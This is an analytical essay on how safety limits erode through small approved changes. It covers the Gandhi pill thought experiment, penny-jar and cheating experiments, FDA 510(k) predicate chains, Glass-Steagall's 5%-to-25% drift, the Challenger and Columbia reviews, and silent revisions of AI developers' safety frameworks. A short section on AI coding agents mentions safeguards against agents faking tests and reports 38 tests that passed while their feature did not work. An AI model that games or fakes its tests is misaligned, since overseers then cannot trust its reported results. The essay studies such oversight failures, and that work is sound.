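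Suppose that Gandhi, at every stage, is comfortable with losing up to five more percentage points of his pacifism. The original Gandhi would take five pills and stop at 95%. But the next decision belongs to the Gandhi at 95%, who is comfortable with 90%. The Gandhi at 90% is comfortable with 85%, and so on until no pacifism remains. Each of them applies the same standard honestly, but measures the loss from his own current level of pacifism.

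Here the reviewer's own values shift, which is harder to fix than a shifting baseline in a document. The warehouse board forgot to look at the original cap, and checking it would have revealed the change. Checking might not help a Gandhi who has only 60% of his original pacifism, because he could look up his old views and find them silly.

Refusing the first pill would prevent the slide, but Gandhi would have to turn down $5 million to avoid a change that hardly matters. The proposed remedy is to fix a line in advance. Gandhi decides on five pills and deters himself from taking a sixth, for instance by giving his most valued possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he does. The line at 95% works because it is the one everybody expects him to hold, and if he gave it up he would have no obvious place to stop. It is otherwise no more special than 94%. Game theorists call such a conspicuous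 point a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

The remedy works only if the friend who enforces the line hasn't taken the pills, because Gandhi at 95% would happily draw a new line at 90%. Similarly, if a safety board can raise its own cumulative limit by an ordinary vote, nobody outside the board is holding it to that limit.

A more basic objection is that the story assumes the pill makes Gandhi's judgement worse. Reviewers also change because they learn things, in which case the later reviewer is the better judge and a fixed line preserves an old mistake. The two kinds of change may feel much the same to the reviewer. That seems a good reason to let an outsider move the line when the evidence supports it, rather than to have no line.

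### Foresight can block good changes

People may reject a first step they would otherwise like if they expect it to lead to later steps they oppose. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) analyse it mathematically in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* for decisions that change who will make the next decision.

In one of their examples, an elite rules as an absolute monarchy. It would be better off in a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, where the elite loses its privileges. With illustrative payoffs to the elite of 5 units a year under absolute rule, 7 under a constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, a short-sighted elite reforms to gain 2 units a year. If democracy follows a year later, the elite then gets 3 units a year less than under absolute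 rule, and by the end of the second year it is worse off overall. An elite that cares enough about the future refuses the reform, even though both it and the middle class prefer constitutional monarchy to absolute rule.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show more generally that an arrangement can survive because the alternatives to it are unstable. A safety officer might think 1.04 m/s is fine but vote against it, expecting the requests to continue until they reach 2.67 m/s. The vote looks stubborn to outsiders, and the operator loses a harmless improvement.

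If a credible limit prevents everyone in the room from raising the cap above 1.2 m/s, the officer can approve 1.04 m/s on its merits. Volokh similarly argues that a secure constitutional right to own guns could make gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would no longer have to fear confiscation. Applicants with reasonable requests can therefore benefit from cumulative limits, even though such limits are usually thought of as a burden on applicants.

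The officer's forecast could also be wrong. If a good amendment is blocked for fear of later ones that would never have come, the amendment's benefits are lost, and there is no accident report to learn from.

### Experiments on gradual misconduct

The best-known experiment on whether people tolerate gradual change better than sudden change no longer has the support of one of its two authors. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four laboratory studies. In the first, 76 participants, mostly students, looked at pictures of jars of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of how much money the jars held. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10%.

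Every jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other group saw the estimates climb by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14 in round 11. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the abrupt group. The difference is about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

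The payments imitated those of an auditor who is paid by the client. Participants received 4% of every estimate they approved, but 10% of cases were randomly checked, and participants lost $5 if the checked estimate was too high. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so even someone who knew it was inflated had no financial reason to refuse.

In a study of 148 participants who received a flat fee, Gino and Bazerman reported that the approval rate was still higher in the gradual group (31%) than in the abrupt group (16%). In another study, 65 participants earned $1 for each correct judgement, and the rates were 19% and 3%. In a further study, 74 participants watched the estimates change and then made their own for money. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, which suggests that the gradual increase may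 have affected how much money people saw in the jar.

These results now deserve very little weight. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025) quotes Ziani, a researcher who failed to replicate a different paper that Gino co-wrote and found serious anomalies when comparing the two datasets. This makes the missing raw data more concerning, though it isn't evidence about the penny jars.

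One pattern in the published figures was always difficult to explain. In round 11, the estimate shown to the gradual group rose by the usual 43 cents, yet only 26% approved it. In the next round the estimate was practically the same, and 61% approved it. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may have become less sensitive to repeated violations, but this group had already seen inflated estimates for nine rounds.

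*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian, 2015) studied people's own cheating by giving participants a series of problem-solving tasks with chances to cheat for money. According to results quoted by Big Think, when the rewards grew from round to round, 50% of participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did so.

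The team attributes the difference to moral disengagement, finding excuses that make misconduct feel acceptable. Two of the researchers told UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* that people think nobody got hurt or everyone does it, and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) draws a possible remedy from the same experiments, which is getting people to concentrate on preventing harm.

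The gap between 60% and 30% is striking, but the comparison can't separate the effect of gradually rising temptation from that of practice at cheating, because one group had both and the other had neither. Even if practice explains the whole difference, the result is still relevant to people who bend a rule repeatedly. It is less relevant to reviewers, who judge somebody else's request and may not need to invent excuses.

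### How people's sense of normal moves

*Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (Moore et al., 2019) provides better evidence for a moving baseline. Moore and colleagues combined more than two billion Twitter posts with local temperature records from across the continental United States. People posted about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but they posted less if the same temperatures kept coming back. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced roughly two to eight years earlier.

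They also checked whether people had simply adapted. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative in tone, even after people had stopped mentioning the weather. Apparently, people no longer found the conditions remarkable but still minded them.

A reviewer with that kind of memory would miss most of the change in a long series. Suppose the warehouse board raises its cap by 4% once a year, and its members think of the cap from five years ago as normal. In year 25 they compare 2.67 m/s with 2.19 and see a rise of 22%, the same rise they would see in year 10 or year 50. This is only an analogy, since the Twitter users weren't asked to approve changes in the weather against a written rule. But it does suggest that a board won't remember the original baseline, and that someone needs to put it on the form.

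Other experiments seem to point in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning them about the effect nor paying them to be consistent stopped it.

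The same thing happened with more serious judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people acting as an ethics committee rejected proposals they would previously have approved. A review board that rarely sees a dangerous request might therefore become stricter over time and treat trivial amendments as alarming.

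When Levari and colleagues reversed the dots experiment by making blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. This fits the claim that standards follow recent experience and contradicts the claim that they always loosen. It also suggests that an applicant could make a moderately bad request look acceptable by filing several outrageous ones alongside it, an effect similar to the expensive camera's on the mid-range model.

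### Making gradual change visible

If reviewers fail to notice slow change, a better display might help. *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (Liu et al., 2025) compared two ways of showing the same warming trend. Some participants saw a town's winter temperatures over several decades, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Across experiments with 799 participants, those who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater, a small to moderate effect by the usual standards in psychology.

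Temperatures go up and down, which hides the trend. In the lake display, people see many frozen winters followed by few, and they perceive a sudden shift between them. Follow-up experiments and a computer model supported this explanation. Liu and colleagues describe the sudden shift as an illusion because the warming was gradual in both displays.

A safety board could try something similar by attaching a yes-or-no question to every amendment, such as whether a loaded robot at the new speed would still stop within the distance the original rule assumed. After a few amendments the answer changes from yes to no, which is harder to approve without scrutiny than another 4% change. The drawback is that the board may overreact when the answer changes and relax too much before then, while it is still yes. Liu and colleagues also showed participants the whole history at once. A better chart of that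 history doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the latest amendment.

### From penny jars to amendment boards

Reviewing an amendment differs from all of these tasks. The participants were mostly students or members of the public who made quick judgements, alone, about things they couldn't measure, such as the number of pennies in a photograph. A board member can read "1.00" and "1.04" on the page, look up the old files, ask an engineer and take a week over it. The laboratory effects that depend on people not noticing a change should therefore matter much less for a numerical limit, but they may matter more for wording. A reader could easily miss "must" becoming "should", and then "should where practicable", across three versions of a long document.

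Unlike students in a laboratory, real reviewers have a backlog and meet the same applicants every month, and some work for the company that wants the relaxation. Volokh expects apathy, deference and the fear of seeming petty under these conditions, which the experiments above hardly test. A useful study would give experienced reviewers a real rule and ask them to approve the same total relaxation either in one request or in ten, with the history of earlier changes available but not attached.

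Legal amendments also leave a record, which misconduct usually doesn't, so researchers can compare successive versions and see what reviewers approved. This evidence lacks a control group, but it concerns the actual task of reviewing amendments.

### AI models that edit and review

Language models now write and review long series of code changes, which offers another way to study how small edits add up. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had a model "improve" programs repeatedly, using four styles of prompt, and examined 400 samples for security flaws. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The kinds of flaw differed with the style of prompt.

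Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, so this is evidence about how flaws accumulate, not about why reviewers approve changes. Models have also become much better at programming since then, so the rate may be out of date. Shukla and colleagues recommend that a human check the code between rounds. That would surely help, but a person who looks only at what changed since the last round is making a stepwise check, which can miss flaws that arise from the combination of an old edit and a new one. Finding those flaws requires a fresh review of the whole program.

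*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) cites research in which 90.6% of the code changes that AI agents submitted received no human review. It also cites a study of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Their output rose by 281% in the first month and the gain had disappeared by the third, but a 30% increase in warnings from automated code checkers and a 42% increase in code complexity remained.

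Roy built a system of AI agents that tries to prevent this kind of decline as they work. Over more than 285 rounds on two commercial products, the agents found faults, fixed them and merged at least 1,094 changes, at a cost of about 38 cents each. Models other than the one that wrote a change had to challenge it before it was merged. Other safeguards included an automatic pause if quality measures fell, and tests that the author of the code couldn't see or fake. Ordinary tests were not enough, since 38 of them once passed while the feature they covered did not work at all.

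The system's main test for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) checks whether the product is "at least as good as before". Roy reports that it detected no regressions. How reassuring this is depends on whether "before" means the last accepted version or the original.

Roy set out to build software, and the results don't show whether an AI reviewer would approve a relaxation in 25 pieces that it would refuse whole. There is reason to expect it to behave differently from a person. One of Roy's safeguards is a fresh evaluator that isn't told how the change came about. Such a reviewer can't get used to a trend, owes the applicant no favours and won't worry about looking petty. But it also can't tell that a request is the 25th in a series unless someone gives it the other 24.

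## Case histories from medical devices, banking and spaceflight

Reviewers at three American institutions approved long series of small changes, and investigators later worked out what the reviewers had compared at each step. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared new medical devices with older ones, the Federal Reserve compared banks' securities business with an undefined phrase in a 1933 law, and NASA compared damage to its space shuttles with damage on earlier flights.

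### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Premarket approval, the stricter route meant for high-risk devices, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

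A predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress set up the system, or one that the FDA has since cleared through 510(k). So a manufacturer can compare device C with device B, whose own manufacturer compared it with device A. The check is stepwise, but the baseline moves only if the manufacturer picks a recent predicate, and it may pick an old one.

The chains of predicates get long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. They typically cited one predicate each, but the median mesh had 33 different ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. Robles (2021), in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, followed the predicates of 532 orthopaedic devices cleared in 2020 back three links, to about 3,400 different devices. Fewer than 1% of those dated from before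 1976, and almost all the rest had also come through 510(k).

### A hip with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, without a clinical study. In its summary, the manufacturer, DePuy Orthopaedics (2008), listed the hip in Class III, the highest-risk category. Congress had intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval, but it let older types use 510(k) clearance until the FDA wrote a rule for each. In December 2012, 19 types still had no such rule.

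*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used the FDA's database and freedom-of-information office to trace the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 devices over more than five decades. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), DePuy's final comparison matched the hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large femoral head to earlier devices, though the new heads were larger. No earlier device had combined all three features. Each comparison could be fair without anybody having examined the combination, just as a reviewer could assess the removal of a press's guard switch and the removal of its light beam separately without considering the loss of both.

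The registry for England and Wales reported in 2010 that about 13% of patients with DePuy's hip implant had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg think a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the Australian registry showed a high rate of repeat surgery after only nine months.

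The chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL started with three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had long since discontinued them because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other designs. Even if the FDA had compared the ASR XL directly with these hips, it might well have passed, because the original standard was bad and nobody had formally tested it. An absolute standard would have helped, and the FDA eventually imposed roughly that. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* records a final order in February 2016 that moved every metal-on-metal total hip to premarket approval.

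### Predicate creep in a surgical robot

The da Vinci Si, a robot that surgeons steer from a console, is an example of a long chain of changes that did not end in an obvious disaster. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, define *predicate creep* as a cycle of technological change through repeated clearances, each based on a slightly different predicate. They used product codes as a shortcut, because comparing the designs directly takes a long time and the public summaries leave out most technical details. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, so a new code in a device's ancestry suggests that a new technology or use has been introduced.

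The FDA cleared the da Vinci Si surgical robot in February 2009. Lefkovich and Rothenberg found 50 different ancestors and relatives of the robot under 15 product codes. These cited one another so heavily that the full network contained 2,618 entries. They included freezing probes, ultrasonic shears, a surgical sponge and a device for positioning an endoscope (a camera for looking inside the body). The robot combined functions from several of these branches. Surgeons operate with it, but its official description was still "endoscope and accessories". A clearance letter from FDA (2024) put two later da Vinci models under the same heading.

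Product codes are indirect evidence of creep, because a code can change for administrative reasons, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg didn't establish who assigned each one or why. They say that they looked for creep and not for harm, and that the da Vinci had been on sale for over 15 years without a major recall. They also think some creep is necessary, since a route that accepted only identical devices would allow no innovation.

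They worry more that manufacturers could exploit the route deliberately. A company could get clearance for a "step" device that it has no real plan to sell, then cite it as a predicate for a more ambitious one, much as the warehouse operator splits one request into 25. The supporting evidence can also be thin. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of surgical robots' ancestry in which only 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% came with no supporting data at all. The FDA has since changed how it reviews surgical robots, starting in 2014, and in September 2026 it issued draft guidance specifically for them, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026).

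### Predicates with a recall of their own

A chain of predicates can also pass on a fault even if the devices have not gradually changed. If a manufacturer voluntarily recalls a device, others can still cite it as a predicate unless the FDA orders it off the market or a court finds against it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, studied this practice using every 510(k) device with a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021, 156 in all. Class I recalls are the FDA's most serious, used when there is a high probability of serious harm or death.

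The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the 156 recalled devices. Fifty-six of those (44.1%) relied on a predicate that had its own Class I recall. In turn, 104 of the 156 recalled devices had served as predicates for 265 later ones. Devices that the FDA authorised on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

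That is a big effect, and the control group makes it much better evidence than the case of one faulty hip implant. It still doesn't prove that citing a recalled device causes the next recall. Some kinds of device are more dangerous or more closely watched, and matching may not remove all of those differences. A companion study described by the University of Minnesota covered more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Those that cited at least three predicates with an ongoing recall were about 81% more likely to be recalled than those that cited none. Devices that cited several predicates, or newer predicates, also had more recalls.

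Inherited faults fit this topic awkwardly because they are almost the opposite of creep. The new device is dangerous because it resembles the old one too closely. Comparing it with a much earlier device in the chain might help if the fault was introduced in between, but not if the earlier device already had it.

### When small changes need a new review

Manufacturers also alter devices that the FDA has already cleared. They need a new 510(k) submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a series of changes that are each too small to require one could add up to a significant change without review. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, partly addresses this problem. It advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version in their most recently cleared submission and to consider the cumulative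 effect of every change since then.

The FDA compares a device's accumulated changes with the last version it cleared, so each clearance resets the baseline. Suppose an infusion pump may deliver 2% too much of a drug, each design change adds one percentage point, and four added points count as significant. The fourth change brings the error to 6% and triggers a submission. If the FDA clears the pump, the count starts again from 6%. After five such clearances the error is 22%, although a reviewer looked at the accumulated change every time. In practice a reviewer would presumably object long before that, but the reason would be that the total error is too large, which the comparison with the last cleared version doesn't reveal.

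Changes also accumulate in devices that have premarket approval, because manufacturers modify them through supplements. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that an average of one more supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. Causation could run in either direction, since manufacturers also file supplements to fix devices that have problems.

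The FDA has also tried to improve the choice of predicate. In 2018 it considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers towards modern comparisons. Commenters persuaded it that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have a long safety record, while software benefits from recent security features. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft, instead recommends predicates that:

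- went through clearance with well-established test methods;
- perform at least as well as expected;
- have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use;
- have no recall linked to their design.

These recommendations are voluntary and do not change the legal test. They also haven't moved quickly. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put the document on its "Under Construction" list, the lowest tier, which is for guidance it intends to develop as resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

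### The case for the 510(k) route

The FDA argues that comparison is efficient because the agency has already found reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. It can therefore concentrate on the differences, and it asks for more evidence as they grow. This seems sensible for a new model of a well-understood device, since repeating a full trial would delay a useful product and teach doctors very little.

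Recall rates give some support to the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 197 of 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 were recalled, or 6.2%, and only 11 had Class I recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 28,556 devices, the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for those with premarket approval as for 510(k) devices, and the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high.

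The second comparison makes 510(k) look better than it should, because premarket approval, the stricter route, handles the more dangerous devices. It does show that the stricter route doesn't guarantee safety. Rita Redberg, the senior member of the team that traced the hip, said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial, and that high-risk devices should have both.

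### How 5% became 25% in banking

After thousands of bank failures, Congress separated ordinary banking from most securities business in the Banking Act of 1933. The relevant provisions are usually called Glass-Steagall. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliation with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting securities (buying new issues of shares or bonds to resell to investors) or dealing in them. The act exempted some securities, such as US government bonds, and did not say how much business counted as "principally".

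For half a century hardly anybody tested the phrase "engaged principally". In April 1987 the Federal Reserve Board voted 3 to 2, against its chairman Paul Volcker, to let affiliates of Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust underwrite some of the restricted securities. The board reasoned that an affiliate is "engaged principally" in a business only if that business makes up a substantial part of its activity. It thought a limit between 5% and 10% of gross revenue would satisfy the law, and chose 5%. A federal appeals court upheld this reading in 1988 but struck down a second safeguard, a cap on each affiliate's market share.

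In January 1989 the board kept the limit at 5% but widened the types of security allowed within it to include corporate bonds and, after a further review, shares. In September 1989 it raised the limit to 10%, citing the affiliates' satisfactory record. The new limit was still within the range it had considered lawful two years earlier. In 1993 the board let the affiliates adjust the calculation for changes in interest rates, because falling rates had reduced the exempt revenue against which it measured the restricted business.

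In December 1996 the board decided to raise the limit to 25%, from March 1997. After nine years of experience, it concluded that the 10% limit had restricted the affiliates more than the law required. Two months before the new limit took effect, a change in the formula excluded some interest income from restricted revenue.

The limit applied to total revenue, so the amount of restricted business an affiliate could do depended on its exempt revenue and grew faster than the percentage limit. An affiliate that earned $95 million from exempt securities could earn $5 million from restricted ones under the 5% limit, about $10.6 million under the 10% limit and about $31.7 million under the 25% limit. A fivefold increase in the limit therefore allowed about 6.3 times as much restricted revenue. Banks could raise the permitted amount further by moving their government bond trading into the affiliate,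 which increased exempt revenue without reducing restricted revenue.

On paper, the board compared each change with the original wording, asking whether the new limit was consistent with "engaged principally". But those words contained no number, so the board supplied one from its latest reading, which changed with experience. A reviewer can faithfully check every change against a baseline and still drift if the baseline is vague enough. However, the board may have been too cautious in 1987, since in ordinary English a company that earns a quarter of its revenue from something isn't principally engaged in it.

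The final step was a large one, taken after a long public debate. In April 1998 Citicorp announced a merger with Travelers, a financial group that owned an insurer and the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. Existing law gave the combined company at least two years to sell whatever it couldn't lawfully keep, so the merger gave Congress a deadline for changing the law. In November 1999 President Clinton signed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed section 20. Banks still couldn't underwrite most corporate securities, but they could now belong to the same group as a company whose only business was underwriting them. The earlier relaxations had made repeal easier, in the way Volokh describes, because the large banks already had securities businesses and staff to run them.

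### Did it contribute to the 2008 crisis?

People who blame the repeal usually start with Citigroup, the product of that merger. It lost heavily on complex mortgage securities and needed $45 billion of government capital, plus guarantees on about $300 billion of assets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2009 that the repeal's most important effect was on culture. In his account, commercial banks are supposed to look after other people's money conservatively, but once they combined with investment banks, the investment-bank culture of taking big risks for big returns became dominant.

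Defenders of the Glass-Steagall repeal point out that most of the famous failures of 2008 didn't depend on it. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were stand-alone investment banks, AIG was an insurer, and Washington Mutual got into trouble by making bad home loans, which Glass-Steagall had always allowed. Banks could also hold many mortgage securities under the old law. Peter Wallison, a former general counsel of the US Treasury, made this case at length. Repeal also helped the rescue by allowing JPMorgan Chase to buy Bear Stearns.

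The defenders seem to have the better argument about the direct causes. Stiglitz's claim about culture could still be right, but it's very hard to test. It is even harder to blame the crisis on the increase from 5% to 25%, because the limit had been gone for almost a decade by then. The banking case is good evidence that a limit can grow fivefold through reasoned steps, but it provides little evidence that the growth did damage.

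### O-ring damage before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, sealed the joint, and the second was a backup for the first. The original design assumed that hot gas would never reach either ring.

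In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how engineers and managers had come to accept that it did. Vaughan called the process the *normalization of deviance*: people repeatedly find something that departs from what they expected, study it, declare the risk acceptable, and then treat it as normal when they next see it. Some of the main steps, with details from Vaughan and from the presidential commission on the accident, were these:

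| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why reviewers accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten about 1.3 mm into a primary ring | They blamed holes in the protective putty and changed how workers applied it |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | They calculated that erosion could reach 2.3 mm at most, and a test ring still sealed with 2.4 mm missing |
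| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings in two joints | The erosion was within past experience, and the secondary rings had held |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned through a primary ring and eroded the secondary | They blamed a leak test that had missed a badly seated ring, and raised the test pressure |

Within four years, reviewers went from expecting no gas at the rings to accepting a flight in which gas destroyed one ring and damaged its backup. At each review, they mostly compared the new damage with damage that earlier shuttles had survived. The test of a ring with 2.4 mm missing was legitimate engineering, but it showed whether a damaged ring could still seal, not why gas was reaching the rings.

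In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the secondary O-ring in the shuttle's booster joints as a reliable backup, because a joint could open slightly under pressure and leave the ring unable to seal. It issued a waiver in March 1983 so that the shuttle could keep flying, but reviewers went on citing the secondary ring as a reason for confidence. After the April 1985 damage, a NASA manager imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

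The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to NASA's description of a ring that eroded a third of the way through as having a safety factor of three. He replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong." If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage, an engineer doesn't conclude that the bridge is three times as strong as necessary. Feynman also noticed that the criteria in flight readiness reviews often became gradually less strict.

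On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, recommended waiting until the joints were at 12°C or warmer, which was simply the temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damage, which showed no clear link between temperature and damage. The link is easier to see when all 24 earlier launches are included. All three launches below 16°C had damaged O-rings, compared with four of the 21 at 16°C or above.

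Vaughan found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures, signed the forms and believed their own analyses, though not everyone had stopped worrying. This differs from the popular account, in which managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". While some people had come to accept the damage as normal, others were trying to stop the flights, which suggests that authority and schedule pressure also mattered.

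### Foam and waivers before Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. During its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 0.76 kg broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the hole during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's specifications said that the space shuttle's external tank should not shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles, 31 of them more than 2.5 cm across. Because shuttles kept landing safely, staff came to treat the strikes as a maintenance job between flights instead of a danger to the crew.

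The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank. This ramp had shed foam on at least six earlier flights, most recently in October 2002, when a piece hit one of the boosters. Managers approved the next launch on the grounds that the tank was safe to fly, with no new concerns and no added risk. They were probably right that the risk was about the same as on the previous flight, but the specification had ruled out that risk altogether.

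NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components in its most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The board also found that 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers, or formal exceptions, and that more than 36% of the waivers, over 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

The number of waivers is less damning than it looks, because NASA granted them when it couldn't redesign or replace a component, and a spacecraft will always have some parts with no possible backup. The number also doesn't show whether risk was rising, since one waiver may matter more than a thousand others. The neglected reviews are better evidence. NASA had not rewritten its debris rule, so comparing the current text with the original would have revealed nothing. Only regular reviews of the exceptions could have shown how much the rule still prevented.

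### What notorious cases can show

These cases were studied because they ended badly. Investigators looked into the ASR XL after it failed and the O-rings after seven people died, then worked backwards to the approvals. A search of that kind will find small, reasonable-looking steps behind many disasters. It would also find them behind many successes, but gradual relaxations that turn out well are rarely investigated.

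The cases show that small changes can cumulatively weaken safety rules. Trained reviewers with legal authority, written procedures and much at stake have approved a series of steps whose total went far beyond the starting point. The cases don't show how often this happens or what share of such series ends in harm. For example, accepted risks preceded two shuttle accidents, but that doesn't show how many of the other exceptions among the shuttle's 3,233 waivers were dangerous.

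Hindsight also distorts the individual steps. The O-ring erosion found in 1981 was one of many anomalies on a new spacecraft, most of which never hurt anyone. After Challenger, it looks like the start of a gradual weakening of safety standards.

A better study would choose approvals before anyone knew how they turned out, follow each chain forwards, and compare it with similar rules that hadn't been relaxed. The *JAMA* study does part of this by using matched controls. But for most devices, the records aren't good enough to trace the chain back to its start. Robles could follow only about 9% of the 2020 orthopaedic devices completely through four links, and some chains run for decades.

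## Changes between versions of AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish successive versions of their safety policies, so anyone can compare them without waiting for an accident. A frontier safety framework is a company policy that explains how an AI developer will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Most frameworks set thresholds, such as a model's ability to give serious help with a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards or pauses that follow if a model reaches one.

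### How much of each revision developers disclose

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, along with each developer's own account of its changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Seven developers had released at least two versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu's main analysis traced 710 commitments across twelve of those pairs. A commitment is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

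For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the later version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, moved it to another document, or introduced it for the first time. A change was material if it altered at least one of these:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act or take part;
- how strongly it binds the developer;
- what the developer discloses;
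- what the developer must do as a result.

Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, for example, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a revision tightened one part of it and loosened another.

Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was *announced*. If the account mentioned that kind of commitment but gave no direction or substance, the change was *partially announced*. Otherwise it was *silent*. With M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the *silent revision rate* has a strict and a lenient form:

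strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI's second framework made 42 material changes to the first. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is therefore 24/42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 24%.

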